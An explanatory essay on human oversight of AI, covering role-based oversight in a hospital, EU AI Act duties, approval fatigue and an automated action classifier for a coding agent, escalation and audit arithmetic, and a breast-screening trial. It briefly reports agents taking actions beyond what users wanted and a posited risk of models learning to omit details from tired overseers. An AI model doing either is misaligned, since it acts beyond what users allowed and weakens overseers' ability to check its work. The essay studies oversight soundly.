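# Overseeing AI through domain experts, ethics boards and outside institutions

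## What role-based oversight is and who holds which role

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system and step in to prevent or correct harm. At one extreme, a person approves, checks or steers every output. Role-based oversight divides the work among named people and bodies, each with defined tasks, information, powers and duties. Domain experts, meaning people qualified in the task the AI performs, such as radiologists or loan officers, examine outputs. Ethics boards and similar standing committees rule on principles, projects and hard cases. Institutional representatives, such as auditors, regulators and works councils, oversee on behalf of bodies with their own mandates. The idea seems to have no founding text. Its parts come from law, research on how people work with machines, and the practice of companies and public bodies.

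### One hospital, several overseers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through a hypothetical hospital case role by role. A patient arrives with a suspected bleed in the brain, the hospital takes a CT scan, and an AI tool marks suspect regions, gives a probability of haemorrhage and can move the scan up the queue. The twenty researchers, from fields including computer science, psychology and law, developed their framework at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany.

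The radiologist who reports the scan oversees the AI most directly. She compares the AI's flag with the image, the patient's history and any earlier scans. If the flag is wrong, she overrides it and changes the report. Her correction protects that patient, but the AI may make the same mistake on the next scan with the same quirk.

The clinical safety officer is responsible for finding such patterns, using dashboards that show alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports and changes in reporting times after a software update. Every week or month, senior clinicians and safety staff review these figures to try to tell a real drift in the tool's performance from random variation. If, for example, they find that the tool keeps missing bleeds in patients who have had brain surgery, the radiology governance committee can limit it to other patient groups. The clinical lead suspends it for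 the affected uses, informs the hospital's digital team and reports the fault to the vendor. Outside the hospital, regulators and accreditation bodies can order retraining, restrict the tool or withdraw its certification.

This chain is weak near the bottom because the safety officer learns about errors largely from radiologists' overrides. If radiologists accept wrong outputs, the override count stays low and the dashboard shows few problems. Gaube and colleagues list incomplete logs, and averages that hide clinically important errors, among the ways such dashboards fail. Uncritical agreement would do much the same damage. Catching it requires a check that doesn't depend on the reporting radiologist suspecting an error, such as a second reading of randomly selected scans by a senior colleague.

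The boxes in the scheme represent roles, not individuals. The radiologist both uses the tool and oversees it, and a small clinic might give one person several roles, though she would then be auditing her own work. The most immediate overseer doesn't have to be a professional. When the same researchers applied their template to automated insulin delivery, the minute-to-minute overseer was the pump user, who compares the recommended dose with recent meals and physical sensations several times an hour. Clinicians review the aggregate data quarterly.

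They also tried the template on air traffic control and on hiring, where it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. These exercises on paper suggest that writing roles down helps people notice gaps, but nobody measured whether organisations that did so had fewer accidents.

### Loops, layers and degrees

Several overlapping sets of terms describe people's roles in oversight. The oldest is based on the idea of a loop. A person is *in the loop* if she takes part in every decision the system makes or supports, and *on the loop* if she monitors the running system and can step in without handling each decision. *Over the loop* has no settled meaning, but it is best used for people who decide whether the system should run at all, for whom and within what limits. With that usage, the radiologist is in the loop, the safety officer is on the loop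 and the governance committee is over the loop.

The loop terms give a person's position but not what she can change. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into layers according to the kind of intervention:

- *Real-time oversight* halts, modifies or overrides single outputs before they do harm.
- *Systemic oversight* works on data from many cases, often over days or weeks, and changes the system or the work around it, for instance by retraining the model, redesigning an alert or altering the order in which staff read scans.
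- *Compliance oversight* enforces regulations and contracts.

Their general definition has compliance officers monitoring in real time, but their hospital template has this layer relying on periodic audits and incident reports, which is more believable. Overseers in each layer escalate risks they can't fix themselves to a role with more expertise or authority.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford and one of the framework's co-authors, had earlier divided oversight differently, by timing. Oversight is *first-degree* if the human overseer could have changed the initial AI-supported decision, and *second-degree* if they could only correct it afterwards, through review or audit. The distinction may matter when a court has to decide who is liable for damage.

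| Role | In the hospital | Loop | Layer | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert reviewing outputs | Reporting radiologist | In | Real-time | First |
| Domain expert auditing past cases | Senior radiologist, alongside the safety officer | On | Systemic | Second |
| Ethics board or similar committee | Radiology governance committee | Over | Systemic | Second for past scans, but shapes future ones |
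| Institutional representative | Regulator or accreditation body | Over | Compliance | Mostly second |

The committee's row is untidy because its ruling affects past and future scans differently. For last month's scans, the ruling can only correct mistakes after the fact. For next month's patients, it determines whether the AI has any influence on the diagnosis, which looks much more like first-degree oversight. Laux had the same difficulty classifying developers, who set the thresholds at which a system acts, and thought their status had to be decided case by case. The degrees therefore fit particular acts better than job titles. The governance committee is also only the closest thing to an ethics board in this example. It is responsible for clinical safety, whereas an ethics board might consider whether the hospital should use a tool at all if it works less well for some groups of patients.

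An oversight role has little effect without the power to change decisions. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, treats the episode as symbolic oversight. The briefing concentrates on real-time oversight because a person can still act before an output takes effect. This argument is fair for the radiologist but works less well for Ofqual, whose algorithm relied on schools' past results. A reviewer looking at one student's grade would have struggled to see a fault in the method. Ofqual needed someone to review the whole distribution of grades, with the authority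 to block it.

### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act turns part of this into a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes uses in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be in a position to:

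- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Otherwise, they may organise oversight much as they like. Neither article requires a hospital to have a safety officer or a governance committee, and one well-trained radiologist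 with the authority to say no might satisfy the duty to assign an overseer. The articles also don't set a measure of whether overseers catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments, but an overseer who never notices errors could still pass a checklist.

Laux wrote while the Act was still a draft and left open whether second-degree oversight would count under Article 14. The European Parliament had proposed that high-risk systems must allow a thorough investigation after an incident. The adopted Article 14 does not include that wording and covers the period when the system is in use. Article 26 provides a firmer basis for later review through the logs and the duties to monitor and report.

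As of October 2026, none of these duties applies yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation (Annex I), which would normally include head-scan software sold as a medical device.

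The Omnibus kept the wording of both articles but relaxed related rules. The Commission may limit Article 14 for some Annex I products if other EU law protects people at least as well. Employers must support their staff's general AI literacy but need not guarantee a particular level of it, though designated overseers must still be competent. The exemption for older systems probably matters most. If a provider lawfully put a type and model of system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant design change, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore use an unchanged scan reader for years without coming under Article 26.

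### Three claims to test

Role-based oversight concerns which people and institutions hold which powers, whatever tools they use. It differs from *scalable oversight*, which is technical researchers' term for methods in which AI systems help people judge the work of AI, for instance by pointing out flaws in an answer that a person couldn't check alone.

Dividing oversight among roles adds salaries, meetings and delay, so it needs to bring benefits that justify them. The case for it consists of three claims, and the hospital example alone doesn't establish any of them.

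Dividing oversight into roles helps it keep up with volume only if some cases pass without individual review and the other roles reliably catch what then goes wrong. A safety officer can look for patterns across ten thousand scans, and a committee can settle a whole class of cases with one ruling. But in the example the radiologist still reads every scan, so these roles supplement her work without replacing any of it. For systems of many interacting AI agents, Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible and that guardrails may be needed before deployment.

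Another argument is that roles reduce *noise*, the unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. Two radiologists can disagree about one scan, and a single radiologist can read it differently when she is tired. Noise differs from *bias*, which is average error in one direction. Shared criteria, second readers and panels are supposed to make judgments more consistent, but second readers and panels also add judges with their own habits, so noise could increase or decrease.

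The last claim is that oversight roles produce *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with the reliability of the trusted system or body. If overseers have real powers and publish what they find, doctors and patients should learn when to rely on the tool and when not to. But the mere presence of an overseer may reassure people. The EDPS warns that deployers and the people affected may both assume a human will catch any anomaly. That trust would stay just as high even if the overseers caught nothing.

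## Why checking every decision by hand fails

If a person could reliably check every output of an AI system, most other oversight roles would be unnecessary. Nobody can, the argument goes, because AI systems produce more decisions than people can examine with care. People who mostly watch a machine also get worse at noticing its mistakes, and over time they lose the skills they would need to take over. They still take the blame when something goes wrong, although other people chose the system and set its limits. The evidence is fairly good on attention but thinner on lost skills.

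### A hundred approvals a day

Coding agents give some of the most direct evidence, because their makers can count approvals. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands and edits files on the user's computer. In manual mode it asks for permission first, which can mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the share had risen to 97%.

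An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are careless, because an attentive reviewer would also approve 97 of every 100 commands if that many were harmless. To find out whether users are reading the commands, someone has to plant a bad one and see who stops it.

Anthropic tested checking by hand with 1,053 paid testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated check, in which an AI classifier reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. They caught only six commands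 that the automated check missed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a product change. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so real users may check more carefully. It also didn't report how it chose when to show the dangerous command, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others in some other way. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

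Many users remove the manual check themselves. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Users seem to scrutinize bigger decisions more closely. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval before starting work. This fits the idea that people review more effectively when they focus on a few consequential choices, though it isn't proof of better scrutiny, since a plan may simply contain more to disagree with.

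In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, because the check can miss actions the user wouldn't want. In Anthropic's earlier tests on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check let 17% through. Some of those 52 were found because an employee had refused the action, so a careful person can still catch such actions.

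### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise her point in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline. The machine handles the ordinary cases, so the operator gets less practice, but she still has to take on the rare and difficult ones at short notice, without a clear picture of what has happened so far.

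Bainbridge called the overseer's job "an impossible task". Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, gives a reason that applies even when the overseer is rested and well practised. Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one's own.

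Declining attention and declining skill need different remedies, because attention can fall within an afternoon and recover after a break, while lost skill takes practice to rebuild. The testers who approved more dangerous commands late in a session still knew how to program. The evidence in Mitchell and colleagues' review that AI use erodes skill is weaker. It relies partly on developers' own accounts and on early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Studies that compare how professionals work in their own field with and without AI offer a better test.

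Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make AI systems harder to oversee. Developers often train models on human feedback, and a tired overseer approves plans that are fluent and easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will teach models to write confident summaries and leave out details that might have prompted a question. The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk, not something they have observed.

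In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own social psychology experiments, in which people who received direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more over time and missed even obvious errors when it later gave wrong guidance. He argues that time pressure and productivity targets push officials toward the same reliance, because questioning the system takes time and they lose nothing by agreeing with it.

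### Laws that assume an attentive overseer

Many governments nevertheless rely on this overseer as their main safeguard. Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials must have discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven require "meaningful" human input. He found the documents through legislative searches, academic literature and news stories, so the counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide.

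All three approaches fail, in his view. An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Discretion gives officials real power, but they often use it badly. Police in London who used a live facial recognition system judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. Judges in several American jurisdictions, by contrast, often overrode an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants. Whether the extra detentions were errors depends partly on how one weighs liberty against risk. But judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, which is much harder to defend.

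"Meaningful" oversight is supposed to fix this by requiring reviewers to understand the system and weigh all the relevant information. Yet Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify. He reports one exception, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Lawmakers therefore can't assume that reviewers will catch errors, even though some do.

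These policies may themselves cause harm by shifting responsibility to front-line workers. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that a detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen the system and couldn't have made its matches reliable.

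### Does a human final say improve decisions?

Green argues from studies he selected. A meta-analysis, which pools many experiments statistically, gives a broader measure. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. The researchers expressed every difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

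People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), though worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The first comparison shows whether AI helps staff, but testing whether an overseer helps the AI requires comparing the combination with the AI alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. This is likely because people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI.

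More than 95% of the systems in the analysis left the final decision to a human, so they are fairly close to constant manual control. Since organisations tend to adopt AI for tasks it does better than their staff, they may be putting people in charge of the very tasks where human control reduces accuracy. However, oversight has purposes besides average accuracy. A reviewer who spoils several good decisions but prevents one disaster may be worth having, and pooled scores would not show this. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and the baseline is demanding because a manager may not know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better.

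Later work has qualified this result but not overturned it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the original analysis found no overall effect in either direction for experiments from 2022–23 alone. The same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, then repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and again found that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of those results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage.

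Dividing the task between people and AI looks more promising than giving a person the last word on all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the work, although the experiments may have differed in other ways. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared three ways of combining people with AI, including one that delegated subtasks, on 122 test items. All three raised the odds of a correct answer to more than two and a half times those of either people or AI alone. The advantage was no longer statistically significant when the researchers analysed majority votes instead of individual answers. The losses also may not be permanent. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), research has neglected how people learn to work with AI, and they may adapt if they get the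 chance.

This evidence supports role-based oversight only indirectly, because it is about splitting a task between a person and a machine rather than splitting supervision among a reviewer, a committee and an auditor.

### Deciding before anyone has to supervise

Green proposes that governments first decide whether an algorithm should be used in a decision, before any official has to supervise it. He calls this two-stage process institutional oversight.

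The agency first has to justify the algorithm in writing. It must rule out uses that violate fundamental rights, since neither better accuracy nor better supervision would make those acceptable. It then considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness here means accuracy and fairness in rigorous tests on the actual task, along with openness about the code and training data, and the standard rises with the stakes. Green's answers can be set out in a grid:

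| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will share the decision, the agency must also show that they work well together. Developers would first run quick, inexpensive experiments with laypeople, then laboratory experiments with practitioners. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if these experiments suggested that it improved human decisions and that people could oversee it as expected. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

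In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or a democratically accountable body approves or rejects it. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could adapt the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final rule responds to them. If an approved algorithm then caused harm, the public could hold accountable the leaders who justified it, rather than the clerk who followed it.

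Green's evidence counts against domain experts when they review outputs one at a time. Judges and police officers are trained professionals, and they still made these errors. The evidence applies much less to ethics boards, because Green defines human oversight as judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction, and he explicitly excludes people's councils and public task forces. A committee that meets once a month doesn't face hundreds of requests a day, and it can study measured error rates instead of guessing from single outputs.

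Boards can still defer too readily. A committee may accept a vendor's confident report much as an officer accepts a match, and its approval may give the public the same false reassurance. One case in Green's paper is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to consult it when sentencing, provided that it didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a tool can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so one that may never change a decision is useless. On Green's reading, these senior judges got it wrong even though they deliberated at length on whether courts could use the system at all.

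Green offers no evidence that councils or comment periods lead to better choices of algorithms, and he accepts that achieving strong public participation is still an unsolved problem. The other half of his proposal, requiring tests before adoption, is better supported.

### Redesigning the overseer's job

Mitchell and colleagues draw a different lesson from the irony of automation. They want people to keep supervising AI agents in real time, because nobody can test in advance everything a flexible agent might do. They would change the agents and the working day to make that supervision manageable.

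Developers could have the overseer record her own judgment before the interface shows her the AI's. They could also request approval only for actions that need human judgment, group related actions into one review, and require an explicit check before a consequential step. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have them practise regularly without AI, and make sure that the person approving an output doesn't benefit from its approval.

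They could also plant known errors and see whether overseers catch them. This may be the most useful idea on the list, because it directly measures how well overseers catch errors, which an approval rate leaves uncertain. An overseer who misses a planted error could take a break or be retrained before missing a real one. But the test also lets employers monitor their staff, and staff may learn to spot only the planted errors.

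Green agrees that some of this could help, particularly asking people for a preliminary decision first, but he notes that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Each added check also uses up some of the time that organisations buy AI agents to save. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may prefer systems without such friction, and call for studies of whether their measures work. Even if the measures succeed, they won't restore constant manual control. They divide oversight into roles by limiting what needs approval, spreading the work across shifts and separating overseers from beneficiaries.

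### The right to a human decision

Some defenders of human decisions think the affected person is owed individual attention even if it doesn't make the decision more accurate. Whether to refuse a benefit or impose a prison sentence depends on someone's particular circumstances, and they think a person who can understand those circumstances should consider them. Green cites the legal scholar Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis, and Aziz Huq, who doubts that a general right to a human decision is wise.

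Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the best-known legal expression of the idea. With several exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European data protection authorities have said that human involvement must be meaningful rather than token.

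Some people value the right to individual consideration by a human for its own sake, and low accuracy doesn't refute their argument. A patient might reasonably want a doctor to listen to her even if a machine would have reached the same diagnosis. But the argument is weaker when reviewers don't pay attention. An official who approves 97% of cases by reflex gives nobody individual consideration, so anyone who values that right has good reason to object to mass approval.

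The right also covers much less than constant manual control does. It applies to significant decisions about people, and deleting a file usually isn't one. Twelve of the policies in Green's survey let people request human intervention after an automated decision, which keeps the number of reviews manageable. But the person already harmed then has to know that the right exists and have the means to use it. An agency could reduce that burden by sending the most serious decisions to a reviewer without waiting for a complaint, and giving that reviewer enough time to read the case file.

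## How cases reach the right people, and what that does to workload

A reviewer who reads every output has more work whenever the AI produces more. Organisations can limit this growth in three ways. If they escalate only a small share of cases to experts, the work still grows with volume, but there is much less of it. If they audit a random sample of the other cases, the sample size they need depends on how rare errors are and hardly at all on how many decisions the system makes. If a committee sets a rule for a whole class of cases, its workload depends on how often new kinds of case appear.

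All of these leave many outputs unread, so a lot depends on how well the organisation picks the cases that people do see.

### Choosing which cases to escalate

The simplest method is to sort uses of AI into *risk tiers*, according to how much harm a mistake could do, before the system handles any cases. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose an untested scheme of this kind, with examples from clinical trials. When an AI screens people for a trial, a researcher confirms its choices. When it processes reports of non-serious side effects, it handles most of them alone and flags those it can't settle, such as reports where the side effect might be serious. Tiers take little work to run, but they classify uses of AI rather than individual cases. If the AI confidently mistakes a serious side effect for a minor one, the report stays in the tier that people check least.

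With a *confidence threshold*, the system scores how likely each output is to be right, and outputs at or below a set score go to a person. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, which careful raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. On its own, the fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of paid online raters.

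The researchers then used the raters' verdict wherever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. In those 280 sentences, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Accuracy on the whole set rose to 89.3%. The raters were less accurate than the AI overall, but they still improved the result because their verdicts replaced the AI's only where its confidence was low.

Sending the AI's low-confidence sentences to raters reduced total errors only slightly, from about 236 to about 205. About 125 of the AI's errors were in sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so the raters never saw them, and the raters got about 80 of their own 280 sentences wrong. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably makes the improvement look a little larger than it would on new sentences.

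A confidence threshold ignores whether the person who receives the case would do any better. *Learned deferral*, which computer scientists have studied since at least 2018, takes this into account. Developers collect past cases for which they have the correct answer, the AI's answer and an expert's answer, and train a model to decide when to hand over. In a simple version, the system hands over a case *x* when

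P(expert is right about *x*) − P(AI is right about *x*) > *c*

where *c* is the smallest gain in accuracy that would justify the expert's time. Suppose an AI reads handwritten forms. An illegible form would fall below a confidence threshold and go to a clerk who can't read it either. A good deferral model would learn that passing such forms to the clerk gains nothing, and the organisation could ask the applicant for a new one.

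Training a deferral model requires expert judgments on many cases, including those the AI would normally keep, so the organisation has to pay at least once for the kind of reviewing it hoped to avoid. Jain and colleagues also point out that standard deferral models treat human skill as fixed, whereas their own raters improved with practice until AI assistance that had once helped them no longer did. A deferral model may therefore misjudge the same reviewers a few months after it is trained.

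*Appeals* let the people affected by decisions choose which cases are reviewed. An appeal can bring back a case that the AI decided with complete confidence, and the person appealing may know facts that were never in the file. But people appeal an error only when it hurts them and they notice it. An applicant may complain if a bank wrongly refuses her a loan, but probably not if it wrongly grants her one. A woman whose cancer was missed at screening has no reason to appeal, because she thinks she is healthy. Reviewers will also spend time on appeals against correct decisions.

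### A day with 100,000 decisions

Suppose an AI system makes 100,000 decisions a day. Reviewing every decision for five minutes would take about 8,300 hours, or more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days. If the organisation instead escalates 2% of the decisions to experts, who spend 15 minutes on each, those 2,000 cases would take 500 hours, or about 63 people.

How many errors this catches depends on the routing and on the experts. If escalation picks up 60% of the wrong outputs, experts see 600 of them. If they recognise 70% of those, they catch 420:

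1,000 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 420

The other 580 get through, 400 because nobody looked at them and 180 because an expert looked and missed the error. Both percentages are invented, and real experts may do much better or worse.

Escalation is efficient under these assumptions. A random 2% of cases would contain about 20 errors, and the escalated cases contain 30 times as many. If reviewers checked every case and also recognised 70% of errors, they would catch 700 but need almost 17 times as many hours. With escalation, reviewers catch ten times as many errors per hour.

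However, even perfect experts would catch only 600 errors under this routing, because the other 400 never reach them. Experts can also introduce errors, since 1,400 of the 2,000 escalated outputs were already right. If experts wrongly changed 5% of those, they would add 70 errors, and the net gain would drop from 420 to 350.

### Checking the cases nobody escalated

The experts learn nothing about the 400 errors among the 98,000 cases that were not escalated. Someone has to check a random sample of cases to find out that such errors exist.

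Let *p* be the share of unescalated cases that are wrong. A randomly drawn case is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such cases are all right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the sample includes at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The error rate *p* is 400 ÷ 98,000, or about 0.41%. A sample of *n* cases has a 95% chance of including at least one error when (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), or about 730. When errors are rare, 3 ÷ *p* gives nearly the same answer. At 15 minutes a case, the audit would take about 180 hours, and the organisation wouldn't have to repeat it every day.

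The number of decisions doesn't appear in the formula, which holds as long as the sample is a small part of the total. With a million decisions a day and the same error rate, 730 cases would still be enough. But the figure promises less than it may seem to:

- A sample may include an error that the auditor fails to recognise. If auditors also spot only 70% of errors, they need about 1,050 cases for a 95% chance of finding one.
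- Finding an error is much easier than measuring the error rate. A sample of 730 would contain three errors on average, but it could easily contain one or five. Estimating the rate to within a quarter of its true value would take about 15,000 cases.
- A random sample contains few cases from small groups. If 1% of a hospital's patients have had brain surgery, only about seven of 730 scans will be theirs. To check the AI on those patients, the hospital has to sample them separately, so the work grows with the number of groups it wants to protect.

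Volume also matters if the organisation cares about the number of errors rather than their rate. If auditors find no errors in 730 cases, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 0.4%. At 100,000 decisions a day, that still allows for roughly 400 undetected errors a day, and at a million, 4,000. To be equally confident that a million decisions contained no more than 400 errors, auditors would need to check about 7,300 cases without finding one.

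An audit corrects only the few errors it finds. It's useful mainly because it can lead someone to move the threshold, retrain the model or make a new rule.

### One ruling for many cases

Suppose several weeks of audits show that many of the errors involve applicants who have changed their names, because the AI fails to match their records. A committee could rule that the AI must not decide such cases alone. If there are 500 of these cases a day, containing 150 of the 400 missed errors, that single ruling would add 125 hours of expert work every day and catch about 105 more errors. A better rule might require the system to search for former names before it decides, which would take no expert time.

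Rules save the most labour when software can apply them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how developers put principles for responsible AI into practice. It describes "compliance-as-code", in which engineers translate a legal or ethical requirement into a rule that a program can check. For example, the program can block the release of a new model version that misses a required safety threshold. Many of the studies propose designs or prototypes, but fewer test them in realistic working conditions, so it's still unclear how well this works.

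Some rulings are hard to translate into automated checks. A program can check whether accuracy falls below 95% for any age group, but not whether a letter refusing a benefit is humane. A mistake in a rule also affects every case the rule covers, whereas a bad reviewer affects only her own cases.

If volume in the example grew tenfold and the error rates stayed the same, the workloads would grow very differently:

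| | 100,000 decisions a day | 1,000,000 decisions a day | What mainly drives the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 8,300 hours a day | 83,000 hours a day | Volume |
| Escalating 2% | 500 hours a day | 5,000 hours a day | Volume and the share escalated |
| Auditing 730 cases | 180 hours per audit | 180 hours per audit | How rare errors are |
| Rule-making | Time per ruling | Time per ruling | How often new kinds of case appear |

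### Breast screening with one radiologist or two

Swedish breast screening has provided an unusually good real-world test of routing. European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The MASAI trial tested whether programmes could use an AI risk score to decide which scans needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

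*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the score while reading. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to display only after looking at the images themselves. Radiologists made the final decision about whether to recall a woman for more tests.

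The main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, took longer to measure. Interval cancers are those that screening doesn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the rate after follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

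| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

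Only 7.2% of the examinations in the AI group had a score of 10. As a result, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, although the researchers did not measure how long the readings took. The radiologists also found 29% more cancers, with almost no extra false positives.

If relying on a single reader had let many more cancers through, they should have shown up later as interval cancers, but the interval cancer rate was slightly lower in the AI group. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports a difference of 0.21 per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.70), which could be due to chance. AI-supported reading passed the trial's preplanned test of being at most 20% worse, because the upper limit of the estimate was 18% worse. The trial is therefore good evidence that the new procedure isn't much worse on this outcome, but it doesn't show that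 it's better.

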